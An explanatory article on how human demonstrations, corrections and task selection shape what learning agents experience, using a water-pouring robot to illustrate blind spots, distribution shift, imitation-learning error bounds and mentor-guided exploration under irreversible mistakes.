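# Human guidance, autonomous exploration and the blind spots agents inherit

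## How humans choose what an agent experiences, and what a blind spot is

In machine learning, an agent is a program that repeatedly observes its situation and picks an action, such as a robot controller, a game-playing program or a language model working through a task. Engineers can train an agent to copy people, or they can let it act, score the results and make the high-scoring actions more likely. Many current agents are trained both ways. An agent has evidence only about the situations that came up during training, and people determine many of those situations by giving demonstrations, arranging the scene before each attempt, picking the tasks and stepping in when something is about to break. An agent trained like this may do well in the situations its teachers covered and badly in others. An agent that explores alone also has gaps, though not necessarily the same ones.

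### A robot with a jug

A robot arm, for example, has to pour water from a jug into a glass, up to a line. The *state* is everything about the situation at one moment that affects what happens next. Here it consists of the positions of the jug and glass, the jug's tilt, and the amount of water in each. Several times a second, the robot tilts the jug further, holds it still or tilts it back. Its *policy* is its rule for choosing among these actions in each state. A *reward* is a number that scores the outcome, such as 1 if the glass is filled to the line and the table is dry, and 0 otherwise.

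The *state distribution* is how often each state comes up while a given person or policy is pouring. In *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023) compute it by averaging the probability of being in a state over all the steps of a run. It depends on who or what is pouring, even if the jug and the table stay the same. A three-year-old spends much more time in states with water on the table than a waiter, who rarely spills.

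In *behaviour cloning*, a person steers the arm by remote control through several pours. Each recorded run, or *demonstration*, consists of pairs of a state s and the action a that the person took in it. Training adjusts the policy π to make the recorded actions probable, by minimising the average of −log π(a|s) over all the pairs. The formula doesn't measure what happens to the glass. A policy that predicts the person's actions well in the recorded states gets a good score, regardless of what it would do in other states.

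In *reinforcement learning*, a robot learns by trial. It pours, receives a reward, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, contrasts this optimisation of outcomes with imitation, which fits demonstrated actions. Learning from outcomes requires *exploration*, which means taking actions to learn what they lead to, such as a steeper tilt than the best one so far. Human examples and solitary practice combine easily. In *Robot Gaining Accurate Pouring Skills through Self-Supervised Learning and Generalization* (2020), a robot started from 284 human pours out of nine containers, then practised with unfamiliar containers and materials, adjusting its model to the amounts it actually poured.

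### Why people guide agents at all

Suppose a pour has five stages (reach, grasp, lift, align, tip) and random motion completes each one time in ten, which is a generous estimate. Then one attempt in 100,000 earns the reward. At one attempt a minute, the robot would need about 69 days of nonstop attempts, on average, to succeed once. Until then, every attempt would score 0 and training would have nothing to reinforce.

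Robots with broad prior training face a milder version of this. Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt*, found that these robots' policies often fail outright on a new task because they miss the reward entirely or visit only a narrow set of useful states. One demonstration was often enough to start learning. After copying it, some policies still succeeded in only 2 to 5% of attempts, but the trial-and-error stage could build on those few successes. On a real two-armed robot, about six hours of practice improved the success rate.

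Trials on real hardware also take time and wear out the robot, and a person or machine has to reset the scene. In *To Stir or Not to Stir* (2019), a robot learned about liquids by stirring them, since practice pours take longer and make a mess. Some mistakes can't be undone: an agent exploring at random would learn what boiling water does to a person's hand by pouring it there. That is a good reason to keep an agent away from certain states, but it then collects no data about them.

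### What each form of guidance leaves out

Demonstrations rarely show a robot recovering from trouble, because skilled operators seldom get into it and the people who assemble data sets prefer clean successes. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RaC*, examined a 1% sample of DROID, a widely used collection of robot demonstrations, and found a recovery from a failure or near-failure in only 3.68% of the episodes. Recoveries also take a lot of work to record. *EgoRecovery* (2026) explains that the operator has to cause a meaningful failure, check it, steer the robot out of it and reset the hardware, then repeat the process for each kind of failure. A set of pouring demonstrations may therefore show hundreds of successfully filled glasses and none that tipped over halfway through.

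With *corrections*, the agent pours and a person stops or overrides it when it goes wrong. The data now come from the agent's own behaviour, so they include states closer to the danger. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, using a simple video game where the player must dodge bad fruit. Demonstrations covered states far from the fruit, because a competent demonstrator moves away early, while corrections covered states near it. Corrections still leave out what would have happened if the person had not taken over. If the supervisor always grabs the jug before it overflows, no run contains an overflow, and any error the supervisor misses is recorded as acceptable.

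What the person does after taking over also matters. Hu and colleagues distinguish backing up to a familiar position to try again from pushing on from the position where the robot got stuck. Without instructions, operators mostly push on, so the data contain few examples of backing out. Hu's team required operators to do both, in that order, and then ended the run. Their robot learned to hang a shirt with 78.3% success from five hours of data, while an earlier system had needed about 89 hours to reach 75% on a similar task. The drawback is that a run cut short provides no data on the later stages of the job.

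People also choose the agent's starting positions. *Prepare Before You Act* (2025) gives the example of a robot that can pick up a cup but misses it when a box is in the way, an arrangement unlike its usual starting scenes. Spreading the starts evenly can still leave blind spots. *Mulligan* (2026) reports on a policy trained from 300 evenly spread starts and tested 50 times from each of 80 fixed ones. The policy succeeded in 86% of the runs overall. It succeeded at or near 100% of the time from most starts, but failed most of the time from a small group of positions and angles.

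Testing an agent from its usual starting positions also reveals little about how it handles the middle of a task. *RoboRecover* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six policies on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks, from the normal start and from mid-task points where earlier actions had gone wrong. All six succeeded at least 85% of the time from the normal start, but the highest success rate from the mid-task points was 64%. The size of that drop is partly due to how the researchers picked the points, since they kept only cases that a group of reference policies had solved in 2 to 18 of 20 trials.

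That filter is an example of people *selecting tasks*. It removed cases that the reference policies nearly always failed from both the training and test sets, so a policy trained on the remaining cases never practises on the ones removed. For a language model, selecting tasks largely means selecting prompts, the texts it has to respond to, and the hardest prompts can be left out in the same way. This is sensible, because an agent that never succeeds at a task learns little from it, but giving the remaining data more weight does not make up for the missing cases. *Physical AI* notes that weights change how much an agent sees of each source and cannot supply behaviour that every source lacks.

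Finally, a person can give *hints about where to look* and leave the actions to the agent. In *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (2023), people compare states to indicate which are closer to the goal, and the agent uses these comparisons to direct its exploration. *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback* (2023) uses similar judgements to choose intermediate goals from states the robot has already visited, with some randomness to allow for human error. Such hints take little effort to give, and *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) rates guidance as a better use of people's time than numerical scores. However, the agent collects less data in the directions nobody points it towards. If a person always favours states with the jug above the glass, the robot will seldom try moving the glass. In *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, a wrong hint hampers the search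 but doesn't change the goal, which limits the damage.

### Coverage and distribution shift

*Coverage* is the extent to which the training data include the states and actions a policy will meet or need. Belkhale and colleagues give a calculable version for a single step: the probability that the learned policy's next state lies within a small, fixed distance of some next state in the data. More variety does not always improve coverage, because spreading a fixed number of demonstrations over more states leaves fewer examples near each. In their experiments, greater diversity of states did not reliably go with greater success.

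*Distribution shift* is a difference between the states in training and the states met afterwards. It can open up in two quite different ways.

A gap between demonstrator and learner opens as soon as the learner acts. If a robot pouring water tilts the jug a little too fast, the water stands higher than it did at that point in any demonstration. The policy then has no good example to go on, so its next action is likely to be worse. This is *compounding error*, and there are mathematical bounds on how fast it grows. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a car learning from human drivers. A driver who is braking now was nearly always braking a moment ago, so a cloned policy can predict the data very well by repeating its last action. But when the policy drives the same road itself and brakes once by mistake, it keeps braking.

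Large data sets alone do not close this gap. *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR* (2025) notes that even flexible models trained on a lot of data sometimes make a mistake that takes them outside the demonstrations. In the failed runs inspected in *LEAF* (2026), small deviations likewise led to states that the demonstrations covered poorly, even where training had included the opening scene.

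The other gap appears when the world changes after deployment. If somebody fills the jug with syrup, a robot that copied its demonstrator perfectly would get it wrong, because all its examples involve water. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) call this environment shift in *Learning When to Stop*, giving the example of a car trained on dry, sunny roads that meets a blizzard. If the states an expert would meet in the new conditions do not overlap at all with those in the old conditions, even unlimited demonstrations from the old conditions cannot determine what the agent should do.

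*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a physical robot that had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. Its demonstrations showed two ways of doing so, sliding the bin or picking it up and repositioning it first. Most of the demonstrations used sliding, and the trained policy only ever slid the bin. The researchers then changed how the weight was distributed inside the bin, which the robot could not perceive. Sliding became unreliable and the policy failed every time, even though its training data included the other strategy.

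The two gaps need different remedies. If the robot practises with water, the data will include its own drift, which training can then address. But practising with water will not reveal the problem with syrup, however long the robot does it.

### Four sources of a blind spot

A *blind spot* is a region of states where an agent makes errors that its training gave no sign of. Ramakrishnan and colleagues formally defined the idea for agents trained in simulators. Their example is a car whose simulator contained no ambulances, so it drives on confidently when it meets one. A weakness that shows up as poor scores during training is not a blind spot, because engineers can see it and work on it. Blind spots can come from states that humans never entered, features that humans used but the agent cannot observe, human mistakes that the agent copied, and states that the agent's own exploration never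 reached.

The tipped glass is one of the states the human demonstrators never entered, so their data contain no response to it, and the robot may go on pouring onto the table. A few demonstrations of that accident would help.

They would not help with a feature the agent cannot observe. For example, a robot with only a camera cannot feel a jug grow lighter as it empties, as a person can. In *PanoTac*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had a robot lift an opaque bottle and either pour out the salt or, if the bottle was nearly empty, throw it away. The operators giving the demonstrations heard tones driven by touch sensors in the robot's fingertips. In 20 trials each, a policy trained on these demonstrations with vision alone handled 55% of the bottles correctly, which is about chance, and one trained with the touch readings handled all of them correctly.

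The amount already poured can be just as hard to see. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlowVLA*, asked a robot to pour 100, 200 or 300 grams of water without a scale. During a steady pour, the images and the arm's position hardly change as the water accumulates, so the robot has to decide whether to keep pouring or stop from nearly identical observations. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 758 to 1,453 made the robot better at grasping the pot, but its average error stayed around 70 grams (only 15 and 12 runs, respectively, got far enough to measure). A system that estimated the poured mass from the force on the wrist and the history of the pour reduced the error to 13 grams.

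Copied mistakes are harder to catch, because the agent is doing what it was trained to do. Belkhale and colleagues mention pauses and unsteady movements as common flaws in human demonstrations, mainly because they make the human harder to imitate. A consistent flaw is easier to imitate, but worse for the agent to learn. Suppose every demonstrator sat too high, misjudged the line on the glass and overfilled it by a centimetre. The cloned policy would overfill it too, and would closely match any demonstrations held back for testing. A reward based on a scale under the glass would expose the error, but a reward given by the same people in the same chairs would not.

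That leaves the states the agent's own exploration never reached. A robot practising alone may find early on that a gentle tilt fills the glass, keep to it, and never learn how to pour from a nearly empty jug. Kowshik and colleagues found that a wider range of starting positions broadened what the robot learned in practice, but cases that needed a new way of handling the object remained difficult.

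Human choices can set these limits too. *SPNets* (2018) used reinforcement learning to train a policy that moves a cup to catch poured liquid. In training, the pouring cup always rotated anticlockwise. When it rotated clockwise instead, the policy moved only after the liquid had fallen several centimetres, and missed the first of it. It still caught the vast majority, so the blind spot was mild. The agent had learned from the results of its own actions, but people had set up every training pour to come from one side.

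## What theory says about errors outside the demonstrated states

A cloned policy that is right 99% of the time in the demonstrated states can still fail completely when it acts on its own. How far its performance can drop depends mainly on whether its mistakes lead it to states missing from the data and whether it can get back to familiar ones.

### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the loss from behaviour cloning can grow with the square of the length of the task. Suppose a pour takes T decisions and each step can cost at most 1, for example for water on the table. On average, the cloned policy disagrees with the person in a fraction ε of the states the person visits. The derivation is short, and runs as follows in the form used by Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*:

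1. The person pours, and at every step we check what the policy would have done. The chance of a disagreement is ε at an average step, so the chance of at least one in the whole run is at most T × ε.
2. In a run without any disagreement, the policy would have done exactly what the person did, at the same cost.
3. In a run with a disagreement, the policy may leave the demonstrated states, and its error rate there could be anything. At worst it loses 1 at each of the T steps.
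4. The expected extra cost is therefore at most Tε × T, or T²ε.

At five decisions a second, 20 seconds of pouring takes T = 100 steps. With ε = 0.01, the bound is 100² × 0.01 = 100. That is also the most a policy can lose in 100 steps, so the bound guarantees nothing for a policy that is 99% accurate. With ε = 0.001, the bound is 10. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, as when sorting 100 unrelated photographs, the expected number of mistakes would be 1 with ε = 0.01 and 0.1 with ε = 0.001.

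Some problems behave almost this badly. *Imitation Learning* (Vodrahalli, 2017) describes a contrived game in which the player sees a picture of a 0 or a 1 and presses one of two buttons. In the first round, the correct button is the one in the picture. After that, the button in the picture is correct if the last correct button was 0, and the other button is correct if it was 1. A policy that has learned this rule treats the button it last pressed as the last correct one, so one slip makes every later press wrong until a second slip corrects it. Demonstrations by an expert who never slips don't show how to recover. For a sequence problem of this kind, a formula quoted in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives about 29 wrong presses in 100 rounds if the slip rate is 0.01, and 4.7 if it is 0.001.

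Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, recommends thinking of T as the number of steps over which one mistake can keep having effects, which may be smaller than the total number of decisions. If a robot fills fifty glasses, each from a fresh start, T is the same as for a single pour.

### Asking the expert about the learner's own states

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's remedy is *DAgger*, short for Dataset Aggregation. The robot first trains on ordinary demonstrations. Then it pours by itself, and for every state it reaches, the person says what they would have done there. The robot adds these answers to the data without carrying them out, retrains on everything collected so far and pours again. After several rounds, the engineers keep the policy that does best in a validation test. If the robot tends to tilt the jug too fast, the second round's data will include states where it did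 so, each labelled with the person's correction.

The bound on DAgger's extra cost grows with T instead of T². It holds if the policy disagrees with the person at a rate of only ε in the states *the policy itself* reaches, and if one wrong action adds at most u to the cost of the whole run when the person takes over immediately afterwards.

The linear growth can be derived by replacing the person with the policy one step at a time. At first, the person does all 100 steps. Then the policy does the first step and the person does the other 99. The cost rises only if the two disagree at that step, and then by at most u. Next, the policy does the first two steps, then the first three, and so on. After T = 100 such changes, the policy is doing every step, and the total rise is at most u × T × ε.

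If each disagreement adds 1 to the loss and has no further effect, the bound for T = 100 and ε = 0.01 is 1, compared with 100 for cloning. With ε = 0.001, it is 0.1. If the person needs five steps to correct a mistake, and each step adds 1 to the loss, the bounds are 5 and 0.5. If a mistake cannot be undone, u can be as large as 100, which makes the bound no better than cloning's.

DAgger still has to produce a policy with a low error rate in the states it reaches. For this, Ross and colleagues use *no-regret* learning, a family of methods whose average error over many rounds comes close to that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. In each round, the current policy is evaluated on the states it has just reached. If some policy could match the person's answers across all the rounds with error ε, at least one of the policies trained along the way has roughly that error in the states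 it reaches. The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to uT. The proof also assumes a strongly convex training loss, which deep networks generally lack, but Bagnell reports that the method works remarkably well even where that condition fails.

The comparison of 100 with 1 slightly overstates DAgger's advantage, because ε measures error over different states in each bound. For cloning, it is the error rate in the states the person visits, while for DAgger it covers a wider and more unusual set of states, where the person's answers may be harder to fit.

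In practice the difference can still be large. Ross and colleagues trained a program to steer a kart in a racing game, on a track floating in space where the kart can fall off anywhere. More human laps did not help the cloned policy, because the laps were all very similar and contained no recoveries. According to Bagnell, the kart fell off three to four times per lap under that policy. With DAgger, which added one lap of data per round, the kart had stopped falling off after 15 rounds.

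Another experiment used *Super Mario Bros.*, with a planning program as the expert. The cloned Mario often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped from a distance and never stood right next to one. The data from DAgger's later rounds included those positions, and Mario learned to get out of them. Letting the expert take some of the actions in the early rounds helped slightly (an average distance of 3,030 against 2,980), possibly because the data then contained fewer near-identical scenes of Mario stuck in one place.

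In DAgger, a person says what to do in the states the learner drifts into. If that person misjudges the line on the glass, every answer will repeat the mistake. States that no policy reached during training still have no answers. Spencer and colleagues point out that answering is also hard, because the person has to respond quickly without feeling the effect of their own actions. In later variants, a human is ready to take over instead.

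### The coverage coefficient and the two-worlds argument

The *coverage coefficient* C measures how badly a data set under-represents the states and actions a policy will encounter. For each state s and action a, let d(s,a) be how often the new policy visits that pair and ρ(s,a) how often the pair occurs in the data. C is the largest value of d(s,a)/ρ(s,a). If the robot spends 2% of its steps tilting a jug further when it is already tilted too far, and such steps make up 0.1% of the data, the ratio for those steps is 20.

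No pair comes up more than C times as often under the new policy as it does in the data, so an error rate of ε in the data can become at most C × ε in use. With C = 20, an error rate of 0.1% becomes at most 2%.

If no demonstrator ever knocked the glass over, ρ is zero for every state with a tipped glass. If the robot has any chance of tipping it, the ratio is a positive number divided by zero, so C is infinite. The error rate in the data, however low, then places no limit on the error rate in those states.

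More demonstrations of the same kind cannot fix this. Two worlds could behave identically in every situation the demonstrators entered and differ only once the glass has tipped over. The robot's grip would set the glass upright in world A but break it in world B, where the glass is thinner. Because nobody tipped the glass, both worlds produce the same demonstrations with the same probabilities. Any learning algorithm must therefore produce the same policy in both, or the same mixture of policies if it uses randomness.

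Suppose this policy grips a tipped glass with probability p and otherwise leaves it alone. It is wrong with probability 1 − p in world A and p in world B. At least one of these is one half or more, so no algorithm can guarantee better than a coin toss in both worlds, however many perfect pours it is shown.

The argument fails if the learner has some other source of information. It could try the grip, which would show which world it is in but break the glass in world B. It could ask a person who knows. Or it could start from an assumption that rules out one of the worlds, such as one about how strong drinking glasses are. An infinite C therefore means that the data alone do not determine what to do, though the policy may still act correctly.

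### Conditions under which cloning does better

Spencer and colleagues divide imitation problems into three regimes to explain why engineers often find that cloning works despite the quadratic bound. In the *easy* regime, training can choose from a set of policies that includes the expert's own (theorists call this *realisability*). With enough data, ε then falls towards zero, and so does T²ε. The tipped glass is still missing from the data, but a perfect copy of a careful pourer hardly ever tips it.

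In the *hard* regime, the learner cannot represent the expert's policy exactly, so some error always remains, and it leads to some states that the expert never visits. C is therefore infinite, and without further help from the expert, growth with T² is unavoidable in the worst case.

Spencer and colleagues call the regime between these two *Goldilocks*. Some error always remains, but the expert visits every state now and then. Here C (counted over states only) is finite, and the loss from cloning is at most the smaller of T × C × u × ε and T²ε. With T = 100, u = 1 and ε = 0.001, a coefficient of 5 gives a bound of 0.5 instead of 10. A coefficient of 200 gives 20, so the quadratic bound of 10 is tighter. Spencer and colleagues also show how a simulator can remove the factor C. The learner runs in the simulator to find out which states it reaches, and training then gives more weight to the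 demonstrations that resemble those states. They speculate that this regime is common in real applications, which is plausible where demonstrators are sloppy or varied. If so, experts on call would be less necessary than the worst case suggests.

The extra coverage can come from a policy much worse than the expert's. Chang, Uehara and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning via Offline Data Without Great Coverage*, combine a few expert examples with a large batch of recordings from such a policy. Earlier guarantees typically required *full coverage*, meaning a finite ratio for every policy the robot might follow, including those that drop the jug. Chang and colleagues need a finite ratio only for the expert's policy, so the recordings must include the states and actions the expert would use but can leave out everything else.

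Their method, MILO, first fits a model of how the world responds to actions, using the large batch. It then adds a penalty for every state and action where the batch has few examples and the model is unreliable. Finally, it trains a policy inside the model to match the expert's examples while avoiding the penalties. The bound on the loss has one part that shrinks to zero as the batch grows, and another that grows only linearly with T and halves when the number of expert examples quadruples.

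In a simulated humanoid task, the data consisted of 100 state-action pairs from an expert that scored 3,248 and a million samples from a policy that averaged about 1,505. Cloning failed, while MILO imitated the expert successfully. MILO copes with blind spots by keeping the robot out of them, which is sensible as long as the robot's own actions decide where it goes. If a guest knocks over a glass and the demonstrations never showed a spill, the robot is in a blind spot anyway, and MILO's guarantee no longer helps.

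Foster and colleagues re-examined plain cloning and found that the argument for the quadratic bound is loose. It adds up the chances of a disagreement at every step, as if each disagreement fell in a different run. Suppose a policy is perfect in 99 runs out of 100 and wrong at every step of the remaining one, so its error rate per step is 0.01. But only one run in 100 can go wrong, so the expected loss over 100 steps is at most 1, while the quadratic bound gives 100.

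They proved that ordinary training can keep the share of runs with any disagreement low. The loss to minimise is the usual one for behaviour cloning. The expert must always act the same way in the same state, and the problem must be realisable. With n demonstrations and a set of N candidate policies, the loss is then at most

8 × R × ln(2N/δ) / n,

except with probability δ. R is the most reward a run can earn, and T appears nowhere. If a full glass earns 1 and anything else earns 0, then a million candidate policies and 1,000 demonstrations give a bound of 0.14 at 95% confidence. It is the same for a pour of 100 steps and one of 10,000. If every step earns its own reward, R grows with T and the bound grows linearly.

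Under these conditions, Foster and colleagues also proved that being able to consult an expert brings no general improvement. However, error can again grow quadratically with task length if the policy has separate parameters for each step, which engineers rarely choose, or if the expert acts partly at random. In tests with a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer tasks did not worsen the imitator's relative performance. Results for language generation were similar but less clear.

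This result changes how often a cloned policy is expected to leave the demonstrated states, but not what it can do once it has left them. It also assumes realisability, meaning that the learner is able to represent the expert's policy. The camera-only robot with the salt bottles could not have matched its operators, however many demonstrations it had, because they relied on touch.

### When actions are continuous

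Foster and colleagues' argument counts each action as either the same as the expert's or different. That works for button presses and words, but not for a robot that sets a joint angle. If the expert tilts the joint by 12.3 degrees and the robot by 12.3001, the actions count as different, and this will happen at practically every step. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) measured the size of the errors instead, and found that small errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, which is much faster than quadratic growth.

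In a simplified example from their work, x is the jug's deviation from its intended path. Without correction, the deviation grows by half at each step in two possible worlds, but it stays on the same side in world A and switches sides each time in world B. An expert who never deviates provides no evidence about which world the policy is in. The policy adds a correction of k times x. With k = −1.5, the correction cancels the deviation completely in world A but triples it at each step in world B. With k = 0, the deviation grows by half in both. For any fixed k, it grows by at least half at each step in one of the two worlds. At that rate, a deviation of 1 millimetre becomes nearly 6 centimetres in ten steps.

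This is the two-worlds argument again, with the difference that the blind spot begins a fraction of a millimetre from the demonstrated path.

The main theorem applies to systems that look much safer, where any disturbance dies away quickly, both under the expert's control and with no control at all. The proof uses pairs of such systems that look identical in the demonstrations. To imitate the expert, a policy has to react as the expert does in the demonstrated directions, but any smooth policy that does so makes at least one of the two systems unstable in a direction the demonstrations do not show. The policy's error in use is then at least proportional to 1.05^T times the best achievable error on the demonstrations, until it reaches a ceiling. For T = 100, that factor is about 131. If the system can be unstable without the expert, the factor is 2^T, and no algorithm of any kind can avoid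 it using expert demonstrations alone.

In a simulation of one of the stable systems, the cloned policy's error on held-out demonstrations fell during training while its error in use rose. Random actions did better than all of the several kinds of policy trained there, because the system settled down when nothing consistently pushed it the wrong way.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2026), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, showed that two common practices in robotics avoid this growth. One is *action chunking*, in which the policy observes the state, predicts a short sequence of actions and carries them all out before observing again. In a stable system, errors grow because the policy keeps reacting to its own deviations. While a chunk runs, the policy doesn't react, so the deviation shrinks by itself. If the chunks are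 long enough and the policy would be stable in some model of the system (even an inaccurate one), the total error stays within a constant factor of the error on the demonstrations, however long the task.

The robot must carry out the chunk of actions it predicts, because predicting sixteen actions and using only the first does not give the same protection. In a simulated tool-hanging task with 100 demonstrations, carrying out slightly longer chunks raised the success rate sharply. The policy had full information about the state, so chunking was not making up for something the robot couldn't observe.

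Chunking works badly if the system is unstable by itself, like a broom balanced on a hand. Zhang and colleagues found it disastrous on a simulated running robot. Many robot arms are stable because a fast low-level controller holds them to the commanded position.

For unstable systems, they recommend *noise injection*. While the expert demonstrates, the system adds a small random push to each action but records only the action the expert intended. The data therefore include many slight deviations, each with the expert's response to it. A policy trained on an even mixture of noisy and clean runs has a total error that grows at most linearly with T, provided the motion and the policy are smooth enough.

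In the running task, copying the expert's intended actions improved performance, but copying the noisy actions at the same noise level was catastrophic. Using only noisy runs also causes problems, because the noise shifts the average path away from the expert's usual one.

Noise injection can work with data from far fewer than all possible states because a policy's mistakes affect the world only through its actions. Mistakes in tilting a jug can move the jug and the water but not the ceiling lamp, so the data need no variation in the lamp. Some of the deviations that actions can cause also die out without correction, so the policy needs accurate examples only for those that persist or grow. Random pushes enter through the same actions, so they produce the largest deviations in the directions where deviations persist or grow. The resulting data form a thin tube around the expert's path, wide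 enough to teach the policy how to return to it.

On the simulated runner, simple noise did about as well as more elaborate methods that repeatedly collect new data as the policy improves. Zhang and colleagues conclude that, in theory, close imitation does not require questioning the expert repeatedly, though they leave open whether it helps in practice. They also warn that random pushes may be undesirable for very dexterous robots. A tipped glass lies well outside the tube, and small pushes will seldom produce one. Tipping is also an abrupt change, which the smoothness assumption excludes.

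### Worst cases and pretrained networks

These bounds describe the worst problem within a class, and the button game and the paired systems are deliberately bad cases. Spencer and colleagues found that naive cloning solved the usual research benchmarks well. The bounds also convert a given error rate, ε, into a possible loss, but do not predict a particular robot's error rate. They measure loss relative to the expert, so a robot that overfills every glass as its teachers did has zero loss.

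For a large pretrained network, the formulas are often too loose to be useful. If a network has a billion 16-bit parameters and every setting of them counts as a candidate policy, Foster and colleagues' bound for the pouring robot drops below 1 only after about 89 billion demonstrations. Real networks learn from far fewer, for reasons that a count of policies does not capture. Foster and colleagues also consider the usual assumptions too coarse to explain when cloning becomes unstable in practice.

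The coverage coefficient has a similar weakness, because it ignores how closely states resemble each other. If every demonstration used a clear glass, the ratio is infinite for a blue glass, just as it is for a tipped one. A network already trained on millions of pictures will probably treat the blue glass correctly, because that training has ruled out the world in which blue glasses need different handling. The same training might also lead it to assume that whatever is in the jug flows like water, which would be wrong for syrup. The bounds provide no way to tell which of these assumptions is correct.

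## Theorems on agents that leave exploration to a mentor

Reinforcement learning agents normally fill a gap like the tipped glass by trying things out. But if some mistakes are permanent, an agent that tries everything will eventually make one. Several researchers have therefore studied agents that leave exploration to a *mentor*, a human or trusted system that can choose actions for the agent.

### When mistakes cannot be undone

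Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes that the environment is *ergodic*, which means that a suitable policy can get from any state to any other. In an ergodic kitchen, the robot can mop up every spill and replace every broken glass, so a bad action wastes only time. A *trap* is a set of states that the agent cannot leave, such as those in which the robot's motor has burnt out and nobody is around to replace it.

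*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a minimal example. In one world, action A gives a reward of 1 each time, while action B leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever, whatever the agent does next. In a second world, the two actions are swapped. The agent starts with no evidence about which world it is in, so either action could trap it permanently.

Theorists usually avoid this problem by assuming that there are no traps, or by dividing time into episodes and resetting the environment after each one. Algorithms designed under these assumptions explore freely, and Kosoy notes that without resets they eventually enter every trap they encounter. Training in a simulator helps only if the simulator reproduces the relevant details of the physical world, which is hard to ensure for spacecraft or surgery.

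Another option is to use a weaker standard. An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if, in the long run, it does as well as is still possible from its current situation. An agent stuck in a trap meets this standard because no policy would do better there.

### Destroyed or incapacitated

Even that lower standard is dangerous to meet. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, consider agents that meet it in every *computable* environment, meaning one whose probabilities a program could calculate. These include environments that change over time and never repeat a state. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the *value* of a policy is the expected weighted average of its future rewards, with later rewards usually counting for less.

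The theorem needs only one assumption about the real environment, that no course of action has a value approaching 1, the value of receiving maximal rewards forever. This assumption is called *No Heaven*, and it still allows the agent to earn the maximum reward occasionally. Under this assumption, for any event, with probability 1 either the event will happen or the agent will lose the ability to cause it.

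If the event is the agent's own destruction, either the agent is destroyed or, after some point, it never again has a recognisable opportunity to destroy itself with even a small fixed probability. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world nearly always has such opportunities. The theorem covers every event, so it holds however destruction is defined.

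Behind it is a lemma that such an agent must "try everything". If a situation keeps recurring, say the robot holding a full kettle, the agent will carry out every computable plan from that situation infinitely often. One such plan is to pour the kettle over its own circuits. The proof runs by contradiction:

1. Suppose the robot does this nine times, survives, and never does it again.
2. Imagine a second world that is identical to the real one until the tenth such pour, after which all rewards are maximal for ever.
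3. The tenth pour never comes, so the robot observes the same things in both worlds and behaves the same way in both.
4. In the second world, it keeps passing up a value of 1 for something clearly lower, because the real world has no heaven. It is therefore not asymptotically optimal there.
5. The second world is computable, so the robot was supposed to be asymptotically optimal in it. It must make the tenth pour, and by the same argument the eleventh and all later ones.

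The full proof extends this from single actions to plans of any length. Repeated attempts then lead to destruction. If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of destroying the robot, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 1%, and that chance keeps shrinking towards zero unless the opportunities stop.

The result is slightly weaker for agents that are optimal only on average over time. For them, either the event happens or regular opportunities for it stop. Three agents known to be asymptotically optimal try everything even in a world with a heaven.

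The theorem sets no time limit on the accident, which might come long after the machine's working life. The theorem also holds only if the agent considers it possible that the tenth soaking brings paradise. An engineer can build in assumptions that exclude such worlds, but then there is no guarantee about the worlds excluded. People evidently make similar assumptions. Cohen and colleagues mention that one of them, as a boy, used to wonder if he could fly by jumping off something high enough. He never tested it, though it bothered him that he might be missing something.

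### An agent that stops exploring

A Bayesian agent, which weights each possible world by its probability and maximises expected reward, can also leave a question unanswered. In an example by Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent initially assigns probability 1/2 to the second action always giving 0 and 1/4 to it giving 1 from the start, and it spreads the remaining 1/4 over later starting points. Each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the previous one's.

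Always taking the safe action has a value of 0.5. Suppose the agent instead tries the uncertain action once, on the first step. With probability 1/4 the action gives a reward, and the agent can keep taking it for a value of 1. Otherwise the agent loses one step's reward and returns to the safe action, for a value of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The expected value of trying once is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875, which is higher than 0.5.

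Suppose the agent tries the action at step 100 and gets no reward. That rules out every world where the action would have started giving reward by then, and the probability that it never will rises to 102/103. Another attempt is worth at most 102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103 × 1, or about 0.455, so the agent sticks with the safe action. If the other action starts giving reward at step 150, the agent will never find out. Cohen and colleagues think it reasonable to stop exploring, given what happens to agents that don't. Still, the agent is left with a blind spot that didn't come from a human. Where it lies depends on the agent's initial beliefs and on when it happened to try the action.

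### Mentee

Cohen and colleagues note that parents try to keep a child's surroundings nearly ergodic, so that exploring may lead to a broken arm but not a broken neck. They suggest that artificial agents may need a theory of parenting too. Their agent, *Mentee*, explores only by letting a mentor act. It updates its beliefs about how the world works after every step, and its beliefs about the mentor's policy after every step the mentor takes. When the mentor isn't acting, Mentee takes the action with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs.

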